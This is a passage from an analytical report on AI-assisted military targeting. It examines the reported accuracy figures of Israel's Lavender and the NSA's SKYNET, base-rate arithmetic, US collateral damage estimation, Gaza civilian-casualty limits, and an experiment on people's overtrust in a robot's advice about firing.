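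The witnesses also saw only part of the process. Tal Mimran, the former army legal adviser, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the software's suggestions at a later stage, where an analyst might not see it. A former senior military official told the Post that reports to the leadership did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so a general could sincerely deny relying on Lavender while approving targets that came from it.

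### The 10 percent figure

Abraham's article does not make clear whether the 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender refers to identifying links to Hamas or membership of its military wing. He puts "errors" in quotation marks in his introduction, presumably because what counts as an error depends on how a militant is defined.

Reports soon dropped the quotation marks and the definition. Ynetnews reported a "90% accuracy rate" without saying what Lavender was accurate about. Meyer wrote that it was 90 percent accurate in identifying militants, which is the stricter reading of an ambiguous figure. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, restated the figure as a known error rate of 10 percent.

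The sample supports applying the 10 percent error rate only to the 37,000 people Lavender flagged, which would be 3,700 errors, and only at the threshold then in use. It does not support applying the rate to everyone Lavender scored, which would be up to 230,000 errors. The rate also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the identification was right, so it does not mean that nine in ten of the dead were militants.

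### Files that would settle the dispute

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems. The code would show how Lavender calculates a score. To find out whether anyone questioned the score, investigators would need the logs that record when an analyst opened a name, what else he looked at and when he approved it, and a few thousand entries from October and November 2023 would be more useful than another dozen interviews.

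The army told the Times that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel may already have some of these files.

In the table, "one source" means one news investigation, however many people it quotes.

| Claim | Grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses Lavender and the Gospel in intelligence work on targets | Accepted by both sides | Not in dispute |
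| The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects to analysts | Accepted by both sides | Not in dispute |
| A person formally approves each strike | Accepted by both sides | Not in dispute |
| The army used software to score people by their similarity to militants | Several independent sources, including the army's own lecturer; the army denies it | Lavender's technical documents and saved scores |
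| Some units treated a Lavender listing as enough | Several sources who may overlap; the army denies that it was policy | Unit orders and approval logs from late 2023 |
| The army cut the required corroboration from two pieces of intelligence to one | One source (two people in the Post) | Dated versions of the standard procedure |
| Lavender flagged about 37,000 people at its peak | One source (four of Abraham's officers) | Saved lists and a history of the threshold |
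| A sample found Lavender right 90 percent of the time | One source (Abraham's officers) | The checkers' instructions and results |
| How often analysts rejected the software's suggestions | Unknown | Approval logs |
| How many people the army killed because Lavender wrongly flagged them | Unknown | Target files matched to the names of the dead |

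## Statistical analysis: error rates of systems that classify people

Outsiders cannot inspect Lavender, but they can check whether the figures its users gave to journalists are consistent. Some test results leaked from SKYNET, an American program that scored phone users in Pakistan, so outsiders can analyze it in more detail.

### How a small error rate produces many wrong names

The share of a system's flags that are correct depends on its recall, the base rate and the false positive rate. The base rate is the share of the population who are militants, and the false positive rate is the share of non-militants the system flags.

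Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants, a base rate of 1.3 percent. A system with 90 percent recall flags 27,000 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 2,270,000 people, that adds 22,700 wrong names. The list then has 49,700 names, of which 54 percent are correct. In general:

share of flags correct = (recall × militants) ÷ (recall × militants + false positive rate × non-militants)

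This system classifies 99 percent of non-militants correctly, yet nearly half the people on its list are not militants. Non-militants outnumber militants by about 76 to one, so the 1 percent it misclassifies is a large group compared with the militants it identifies. The table shows results for other false positive rates with the same population and recall.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
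|---|---|---|
| 5% | 113,500 | 19% |
| 1% | 22,700 | 54% |
| 0.5% | 11,350 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 2,270 | 92% |

For a list of 37,000 names to be 90 percent correct, at most 3,700 can be wrong. The system can therefore flag only about 0.16 percent of non-militants, or one in 600.

This is less demanding than it sounds, because the 2.3 million include young children and elderly women, whom any sensible system would rule out. If about a quarter of residents are adult men, and all the wrong flags fall on them, the system could flag about one innocent man in 150 and still reach 90 percent. A false positive rate for the whole population can therefore overstate how well a system distinguishes between young men, which is the hard part of the task.

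The share of flags that are correct also changes when a system is used on a new population. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces. It calculates that a system with 95 percent recall and 95 percent of its flags correct could still produce 4,800 to 9,600 wrongful convictions in London. The number could be higher if those figures came from a test in which half the people were criminals. The false positive rate would then be 5 percent, and in a city where 1 percent of people are criminals, only 16 percent of the flags would be correct.

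### Whether 90 percent fits with 37,000

If 90 percent of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were militants, that would be 33,300 militants, more than the 25,000 to 30,000 Hamas fighters in the prewar estimates that The Guardian cited.

Members of Islamic Jihad can explain some of the excess. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an internal Israeli list of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as of May 2025. The list names 34,973 members of Hamas and 12,702 of Islamic Jihad, with a few in both. Adding the Islamic Jihad names to the prewar estimate for Hamas gives about 38,000 to 43,000, which is more than 33,300. But the list may include people who joined during the war, and it reportedly came from captured documents that the reporters could not verify.

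The estimate for Hamas may also have been too low. The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas forces are making a substantial comeback in the Gaza Strip* mentioned prewar estimates of up to 40,000, a number the newspaper's source considered more accurate. The National's *About 40,000 Palestinian armed militants remain in Gaza, Israeli army claims* (2025) relayed reports that the militant groups had about as many fighters in May 2025 as before the war.

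So the 90 percent figure is possible only if Lavender found most of the militants in Gaza. The table's middle column gives the recall it would have needed. The last column gives the share of the 37,000 flags that would be correct at 70 percent recall.

| Militants in Gaza | Recall needed for 90% correct | Share correct at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | impossible | 47% |
| 30,000 | impossible | 57% |
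| 40,000 | 83% | 76% |
| 47,653 | 70% | 90% |

Nobody has published Lavender's recall, the share of all militants it identified. A recall of 70 to 83 percent would be high for a system whose main task was to identify junior militants whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

A wider definition of "operative" would make the task easier. If the term included police officers and civil defence workers, as B. told Abraham it sometimes did, Lavender could have identified 33,300 people with real links to Hamas, many of whom were not fighters.

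The 90 percent figure may also come from a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names. Suppose the army checked Lavender when it flagged 20,000 people, and 18,000 of them were militants. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60 percent are militants. Only 76 percent of the 37,000 names are now correct. The error rate is 40 percent among the added names, compared with 24 percent for the whole list.

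These explanations can all be partly true. Including Islamic Jihad is enough to make the figures consistent, but the officers' accounts of changing definitions and thresholds give good reason to doubt that 90 percent of the 37,000 were fighters.

### What a few hundred names can prove

If the army sampled 300 of the names Lavender flagged and 270 were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share correct, which allows for chance in sampling, would run from about 86 to 93 percent. On a list of 37,000 names, between about 2,600 and 5,200 would be wrong.

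This range holds only for the threshold, period and definition of a militant used in the check, and it applies to the list as a whole. Suppose the 60 people with the lowest scores in the sample included 20 of the 30 errors. Lavender's classifications would then be correct for 96 percent of the higher-scoring people but only 67 percent of the lowest-scoring ones. An officer who treated every name as 90 percent certain would be too confident about the lowest-scoring people, whose classifications most needed checking.

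The confidence interval also does not account for mistakes by the checkers. If 75 of every 100 flags are correct, and the checkers wrongly approve 15 of the other 25, the sample will show 90 percent correct. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

A sample of flagged people cannot measure recall, because it excludes the militants Lavender missed. Estimating the number of missed militants would take a very large random sample of people below the threshold. If 10,000 of those roughly 2.26 million people were militants, a random sample of 300 would include one or two on average.

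### SKYNET

The NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of top-secret slides from June 2012, describes an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept (2015) published the slides, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The analysts had records for about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan. The records showed where phones had been and which numbers they had called, but not what anyone said. The software used 80 features of how each phone was used. A related presentation listed signs such as frequent SIM swapping, receiving calls but never making them, overnight trips, and travel from Peshawar to Lahore.

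The NSA had phone data for only seven known couriers. To test the software, analysts trained it on six of them and on random Pakistani phones, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier each time. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

Their first method compared each phone with the average of the known couriers. The second, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of tests on their features. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. They reported the false positive rate at the threshold where each method missed half of the couriers. The last column of the table applies that rate to all 55 million phones.

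| Method | False positive rate | Wrong flags among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The improvement is large, but couriers are extremely rare. Suppose there were 1,000, which is probably an overestimate. At 50 percent recall, the software would find 500. About one flag in 200 would be correct if there were 99,000 wrong flags, and about one in ten if there were 4,400.

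SKYNET's false positive rate of 0.18 percent is close to the 0.16 percent that Lavender would have needed for its list to be 90 percent correct. A rate that low could produce such a list in Gaza because at least one in about 77 residents was a militant. In the Pakistani example, only one phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier, so almost the same rate produces a list that is more than 99 percent wrong.

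The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were phones that the NSA was already monitoring, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it is some evidence that the scores picked up a real pattern. But the NSA monitors people for many reasons, and the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service. The extra training examples came from intelligence reports, so some may have belonged to people already under surveillance, in which case the software was partly returning phones it had been trained on.

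### The journalist at the top of the list

Among phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, the analysts thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Their slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his job required him to phone militants and travel to meet them. The Committee to Protect Journalists objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism (CPJ, 2015).

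Zaidan was already on a terrorism watch list when SKYNET gave him a high score, and the NSA declined to explain why he was listed. The analysts seem to have presented the score as a success because it matched the government's existing label. If that label was wrong, the score repeated the error but looked like new evidence.

Zaidan's phone might still have been useful as a lead. Bin Laden's letters show that he worried about the Americans watching journalists, Zaidan in particular, to find al-Qaeda's hiding places. Someone who calls and travels like a courier may well be in contact with people worth finding, which is a reason to investigate the contacts but not evidence that the caller belongs to the group. Zaidan understood the danger of confusing contact with membership. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to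 U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015).

### The dispute over SKYNET

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". Its main expert was Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both.

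Seven couriers are too few to estimate recall precisely. Finding half of them means finding three or four people, and if the software found four, its true recall could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The seven also worked for the same organisation and mostly had similar phone habits, so even a perfect score would show little about couriers who behaved differently.

The NSA's analysts held each courier out of the training data before looking for him, which is a standard way to test a model when examples are scarce. An expert's objection, reported in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), that the NSA had apparently not tested the system on new data is therefore only partly right. The analysts also used 100,000 random phones in training and reported results on 100,000 test phones, but did not make clear whether these were different phones.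 A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples. If the test phones were among those examples, the model would rarely flag them, and the false positive rate on the other 55 million phones would be higher than 0.18 percent.

Others disputed the headline. The Guardian replied that the flagged people were leads for tracking an organisation, not likely targets, and that the program was an experiment (summarised in Gerwitz 2016, *Bureaucratic Agency*). Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise said in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that human analysts probably made the final decisions, but added "or at least I would hope so". Ball himself told the magazine that random forests were a good method and that the problem was poor training data and inadequate validation.

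The replies are right about the headline. The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention strikes. Popular Science put the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the government cannot have been attacking everyone on a list that wrongly included 99,000 people. But the replies do not rule out that SKYNET played a role in some strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and the agency would not answer questions about how it used the program.

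### Known militants and everyone else

SKYNET's training data contained a few known couriers and a large number of people whose status nobody had checked. Human Rights Watch concluded from Colonel Yoav's lecture that Lavender, or a tool with the same technology, learned in a similar way. This method, called positive-unlabelled learning, trains software on confirmed examples of one class and many unlabelled people, who may belong to either class.

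Under mild conditions, positive-unlabeled learning produces the best possible classifier, as Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) note in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Human Rights Watch is therefore too harsh on how such systems learn when it says the method relies heavily on guesswork when applied to a whole population. However, the classifier's performance is hard to measure. Saunders and Freitas (2022), who review 51 articles on such methods in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, point out that many standard scores cannot be calculated exactly when some people's true status is unknown.

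Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 20 are known militants, 60 are militants nobody had identified and 20 are civilians. An analyst who counts everyone except the known militants as a civilian will conclude that 20 percent of the flags are correct, when 80 percent are. That assumption had little effect on the results of the SKYNET test, because with 1,000 couriers in Pakistan, 100,000 random phones would include about two of theirs. It would matter more in Gaza, where 100,000 random people would include about 1,300 militants.

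Faulty labels usually have the opposite effect and make the system look more accurate, since a rescue worker labelled as a militant counts as a success when the system flags him. Jain and colleagues show that analysts can correct for both problems, but only if they know or can estimate the base rate and the share of wrong labels. The base rate in Gaza is disputed, and the share of wrong labels depends on how an operative is defined. The army avoided the first problem by manually looking up each sampled person, but this could not correct a definition that was too broad.

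### Changes in behaviour during war

A model's error rates hold only while people behave roughly as they did in the training data. If displacement and borrowed phones in Gaza raised Lavender's false positive rate from 0.16 to 0.5 percent while it still correctly flagged 33,300 militants, the number of wrong flags would triple to about 11,300. The share of correct flags would fall from 90 to about 75 percent. Officers looking at individual files would be unlikely to notice the change, which is about one extra wrong flag for every 300 non-militants.

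Militants also adapt. Those who stop using phones become harder to find, while civilians keep calling their relatives. As the army kills or captures the militants it has identified, the base rate of militants in the remaining population falls unless the groups recruit replacements. The same software and threshold may therefore produce a worse list in December than in October.

Strikes could in principle provide new data on whether the flags were right. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) argues that American drone strikes almost certainly did not provide such data, because the government counted many unidentified dead as legitimate targets. Feeding those records back into the software would have trained it to treat mistaken flags as correct.

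### Affiliation and lawful targets

Even a perfectly accurate list of people affiliated with Hamas would include people the army may not lawfully attack. Under the rule of distinction, a clerk or police officer in Gaza's Hamas-run government is normally a civilian. One of Abraham's sources asked whether "operative" covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left the group. Phone records could link any of these people to Hamas without showing what the person did.

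Suppose a system flags 100 people, 90 of whom have a link to Hamas, but 20 of those 90 work only in its civil administration and another five left its armed wing years ago. The system is 90 percent accurate about affiliation and 65 percent accurate about current membership of the armed wing. Lawyers also disagree about whether membership alone makes someone a lawful target or whether it depends on the person's role.

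Human Rights Watch also objects that a system that scores a whole population treats everyone as a possible militant, while the law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Scoring people does not by itself violate that presumption, since an analyst can use the score to decide whose file to read, but treating a score above the threshold as proof that someone is a militant would. The law does not set an acceptable error rate for a list, and the duty to verify applies to each target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

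### What a sound validation would require

Before anyone looks at the results, the army would have to write down what it is testing for and how to handle doubtful cases. "Currently serves in a fighting role" is closer to the legal question than "linked to Hamas", which is too vague. Checkers also need to be able to answer "unknown", and the army should report how often they do. If they can't identify 60 of 300 people, leaving those 60 out could make a poor result look good.

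The checkers should not know the system's scores, and mixing flagged names with unflagged ones is one way to ensure this. The checkers also need evidence the system did not use, such as captured membership records, interviews with prisoners or the content of recent calls, because otherwise they may repeat the system's mistakes. Two people should check each name separately, since frequent disagreement would show that the definition was unclear.

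To measure recall, the army would also have to sample people below the threshold. It could sample more heavily just below it, where missed militants are most likely, and then weight the results to represent the whole population. Sampling more heavily just above the threshold would show how quickly flags become less accurate as the army lowers the threshold.

The check would need repeating whenever the threshold, the software or the population's behaviour changed. If the share of correct flags fell from 90 to 85 percent, comparing two samples of 300 names would miss the change more than half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 700 names in each sample. At an hour per name, 200 officers could check 700 names in half a day, although some cases would take much longer.

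The test should also cover the steps after the score. Suppose the system picks the right person, links him to the right phone and places him in the right house, each with 90 percent accuracy. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct in only 73 percent of cases, but a test of the first step alone would still show 90 percent.

The Israeli army may already be able to test some of Lavender's flags. If it kept the 37,000 names, it could compare them with the list of 47,653 that military intelligence later compiled. A name's absence from the later list would not prove that the person was a civilian, and a match could be a different man with the same name. But if the later list came from the groups' own files, it would be a more independent check than reviewing the same phone records again.

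## Rules and estimates for civilian deaths before a strike

Before a planned strike, American and Israeli staff estimate how many civilians it could harm and compare that estimate with a limit commanders have set. The arithmetic is simple enough for software to repeat for thousands of targets. Finding out who else is in each building is much harder, even if software has identified the right man and the right house.

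### The American levels of analysis

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the American method, collateral damage estimation, in their 2015 instruction. The analyst starts with a radius around the target within which a weapon poses more than an accepted risk to civilians. If no civilian building or gathering place lies within that radius, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the result is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, which specifies the weapon and its use more precisely and so usually has a smaller radius.

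| Level | Weapon the analyst considers | Accepted risk at the edge of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any non-nuclear weapon | Under a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | The same |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
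| 5 | The weapon from the earlier levels | None; the analyst estimates casualties |

The radius also allows for inaccuracy. If 90 percent of bombs land within three metres of the aim point, and the target's coordinates are right to within four metres 90 percent of the time, the method adds five metres to the radius (the square root of 3² + 4²).

Analysts can reduce the danger to civilians by setting the bomb to explode underground, changing the direction of attack or moving the aim point. Each of these measures makes the strike harder to carry out, and some put the aircrew at more risk. Some details may have changed, because a July 2024 version has replaced the instruction, according to the syllabus for a five-day course for analysts.

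### From floor space to casualties

At level 5, the analyst looks up how many people a building of that type normally holds. The table has separate rows for houses, schools, hospitals, shops and so on, and separate columns for day, night and special events. The public version leaves the numbers blank. The formula is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

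The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings with any part in the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for buildings that extend into the outer half but not the inner half.

Suppose a three-storey block of flats stands near the missile warehouse. It measures 100 by 50 feet, which gives 15,000 square feet of floor space. Forty percent of that space lies in the outer half of the radius. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night, the estimate is three casualties by day and 7.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to eight. With a limit of five, the analyst would mark the target "day attack only". Moving the aim point by a few metres could put a corner of the block in the inner half, and the same affected area would then give 12 casualties by day and 30 at night, four times the original estimate.

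American manuals call the civilian casualty threshold, the limit for a strike, the noncombatant casualty cutoff value. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 version, the estimate covers injuries as well as deaths. Strikes above the threshold need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority. Defense Daily reports that American doctrine dropped the cutoff value in 2018.

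### What the method leaves out

Identifying the target is mainly someone else's job, so the analyst using this method assumes that the target is what staff think it is. In the warehouse example, a known clinic would make the building "dual-use", and the analyst would count everyone in the affected part as a civilian. If nobody knew about the clinic, the analyst would leave its patients out of the calculation. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets.

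The estimate also leaves out:

- passing cars and pedestrians whose presence staff cannot predict
- weapons that malfunction
- secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored in the target

The method does not apply to tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon and rockets. In dynamic targeting, an observer or aircrew may make a quicker estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded" form of the method and accept that it can increase the risk. They also warn commanders never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count.

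### The Pentagon's casualty files

In the New York Times study *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) compared this process with what happened on the ground. Khan obtained 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. The Times visited the sites of 60 of the incidents judged credible and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of those 60 sites, it found both the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

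In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area when the weapon was already on its way and died. Predicting such deaths is beyond the method's stated limits, though Khan argues that a wider camera view or another drone might have saved many of these people.

Failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the cases in the military's files. At the sites the Times visited, it accounted for nearly three-quarters of civilian deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes relied on scans as short as 11 seconds, and aerial video did not show people indoors.

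In July 2016, American forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. They reported killing 85 fighters and later accepted that up to 24 civilians among the fighters might have died. The Times documented more than 120 civilian deaths. Villagers told Khan that about 200 people had been sleeping in four houses to escape the fighting. That is about 50 people per house, more than a planner would have estimated from a table of normal occupancy.

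The military cited misidentification in only 4 percent of its case files, but the Times found it to be a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents it investigated on site. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague had warned that American reports would undercount such mistakes when few troops were on the ground. The military interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, so it had little chance of learning that it had mistaken civilians for fighters.

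Captain Bill Urban, a military spokesman, told the Times that Islamic State deliberately hid among civilians and that crews often had little time. Both make civilian deaths hard to forecast, but the Times found that civilians also died in strikes planned well in advance.

The visited sites were not a random sample of all strikes, so these percentages do not show how often the method fails. Khan's earlier survey of 103 air strikes in part of northern Iraq provides better evidence. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that one in five of those strikes killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That rate still does not measure the error in each forecast, because planners may have expected some of the deaths. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the American process wherever it systematically underestimates casualties, which would require comparing the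 forecast for each strike with a reliable count of the dead.

### Phone counts in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli officers had to estimate how many people had fled as well as how many normally lived in a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the New York Times that they routinely used a simple model for this. Kingsley and colleagues describe how the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar levels to estimate the share of residents who remained. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate:

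people in the building = prewar residents × share remaining in the sector

According to The Guardian, an Israeli military official told reporters in late 2023 that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained and returned a green, yellow or red signal. A colour is quick to read, but it does not show how far the estimate was below a limit or how old the data were.

The phone model could fail because people without electricity could not charge their phones, and masts sometimes placed a phone in the wrong neighbourhood. Officers also said that the model did not account for how families tend to gather in one place during a war. Estimates also went out of date. In November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

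On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City. It said its target was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. If a fifth of the district's residents remained, the model would have estimated about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' own phones might have found nobody.

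Officers could get a better estimate by hacking the target's phone to listen to the people around him, or by tracing the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that staff often lacked the time or resources to do this, especially for junior militants early in the war.

Starting in November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. The army did not answer the Times's questions about the model. Eleven officers said the army rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even in reviews after a strike. Without those counts, it could not tell how far off the estimates were.

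### Limits of five, 20 and more than 100

The officers who spoke to Abraham said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and at times only five. They said it sometimes allowed more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually.

The New York Times later reported similar numbers from military orders, which it verified with officers who knew their contents. The army has four risk levels, allowing zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths. Two of these match the numbers that officers recalled in the earlier interviews, five and 20. The orders are stronger evidence than the interviews because they are dated and show who received the authority.

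| Date | Rule reported by the Times |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking junior militants who pose no imminent threat to troops |
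| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that endanger more than ten, except those on the most senior commanders |

Four officers said that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, approved a few strikes on Hamas commanders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said that Ibrahim Biari was one of those targets. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the strike on him killed at least 125 other people.

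The October order also made warning shots optional. In 2014, before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, the army phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small projectile on the house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023, it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 other members of the family.

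The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack. It said it still followed the law and that Hamas's tunnels and use of civilian areas affected which precautions were feasible.

### The legal argument about fixed numbers

The proportionality rule sets no permitted number of civilian deaths. A number set in advance leaves out the military advantage and some of the harm, which according to Chatham House (2018) includes disease and damage to civilian property. Under the October orders, military targets included lookouts and money changers as well as fighters. Killing ten civilians to stop a crew about to fire rockets might be proportionate, while killing ten to reach a money changer might not be, though both strikes fall below a limit of 20.

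The argument for thresholds is that they restrict who may approve a strike. An officer with a limit of five civilian deaths must refer a strike that risks more to a superior, and must still reject a strike below the limit if the harm would be excessive. Under the American instruction, whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision needs to go higher are separate questions. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what civilian harm is acceptable.

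This is a good reason to have a threshold, but a high one requires fewer of those discussions. A threshold can also become a quota. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read the limit of 500 endangered civilians a day that way. Individual assessment and a fixed limit can coexist, as the army's reply implies, if officers have time to weigh each strike and reasonably accurate information about who is inside.

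### A thousand houses

Suppose an area has 1,000 houses that each had ten residents before the war, and 70 percent of the residents have left. The phone data correctly show that 3,000 people remain, so the model estimates three in every house. If the limit is five, the estimate for every house is within it.

But families usually leave or stay together. If 300 whole families stayed, 300 houses still hold ten people each and the other 700 are empty. The table shows what to expect if software picks houses at random from this area.

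| Houses on the target list | Houses over the limit | People in those houses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |

If each house on the list has a 30 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one of ten exceeds it is about 97 percent.

The model's total is correct, since 1,000 houses with an average of three people hold 3,000. A commander who checked only the total would see no mistake. But the limit is supposed to stop strikes on full houses, and the average makes them look the same as empty ones. Someone who checked every house would reject 300 strikes and find no civilians in the other 700 houses.

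An automated list can also make the total wrong, because the houses on it are not a random sample. Tracking software such as Where's Daddy? flags a house when a suspect comes home, and he is more likely to go home if his family is still there. Suppose each house has one suspect. On a given night, all 300 suspects whose families stayed come home, but only 100 of the other 700 do. The list then has 400 houses, and the model predicts 1,200 civilians in them, or 3 per house. The true number is 3,000, or 7.5 per house.

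All the estimates also depend on the same phone data. If a network failure halves the phone count, the estimate for every house in the area falls from 3 to 1.5. An analyst's mistake about one house affects only that strike.

Families move, so staff would have to check each house shortly before the strike. At an hour per house, 20 officers working 12-hour days could check at most 240 houses a day, however many the software proposed.

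## How much checking targets receive: experiments and the Minab school strike

Officials who defend targeting software usually point out that a person approves every strike. That approval can take seconds or hours. Checking all 37,000 people Lavender flagged would take about 206 hours at the 20 seconds per name that one Israeli officer said he spent, and 37,000 hours at an hour per name.

The table also includes the time taken to vet a suggestion from Israel's software, which The Washington Post's sources put at three minutes to five hours. The last column applies the same times to 1,000 targets, roughly the number American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran.

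| Time per case | 37,000 names | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

Staff had chosen many of the day's thousand targets long before, so nobody had to check one every 86 seconds, the average rate for a thousand in a day. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers would have looked at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Giving each of the thousand targets an hour of review in one day would take 84 people working 12-hour shifts.

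These figures give only an upper limit on how much checking is possible. A reviewer can spend the whole hour rereading the record that contains the mistake, or can suspect a mistake and approve the target anyway because the software recommends it. Psychologists have studied the second problem more than the first.

### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgment when a machine disagrees. In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a drone warfare simulation. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol showing whether they contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

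The participant gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A human-like robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said when introducing itself that it could be wrong, and had stressed that the decision was the participant's. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed in half of the rounds.

People kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and in 61.9 percent they reversed the decision about firing that their first answer implied. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but only 53.8 percent of their answers were right after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

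The participants did not simply obey the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, these figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones. They also held firm more often when they were initially confident, and were less willing to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse.

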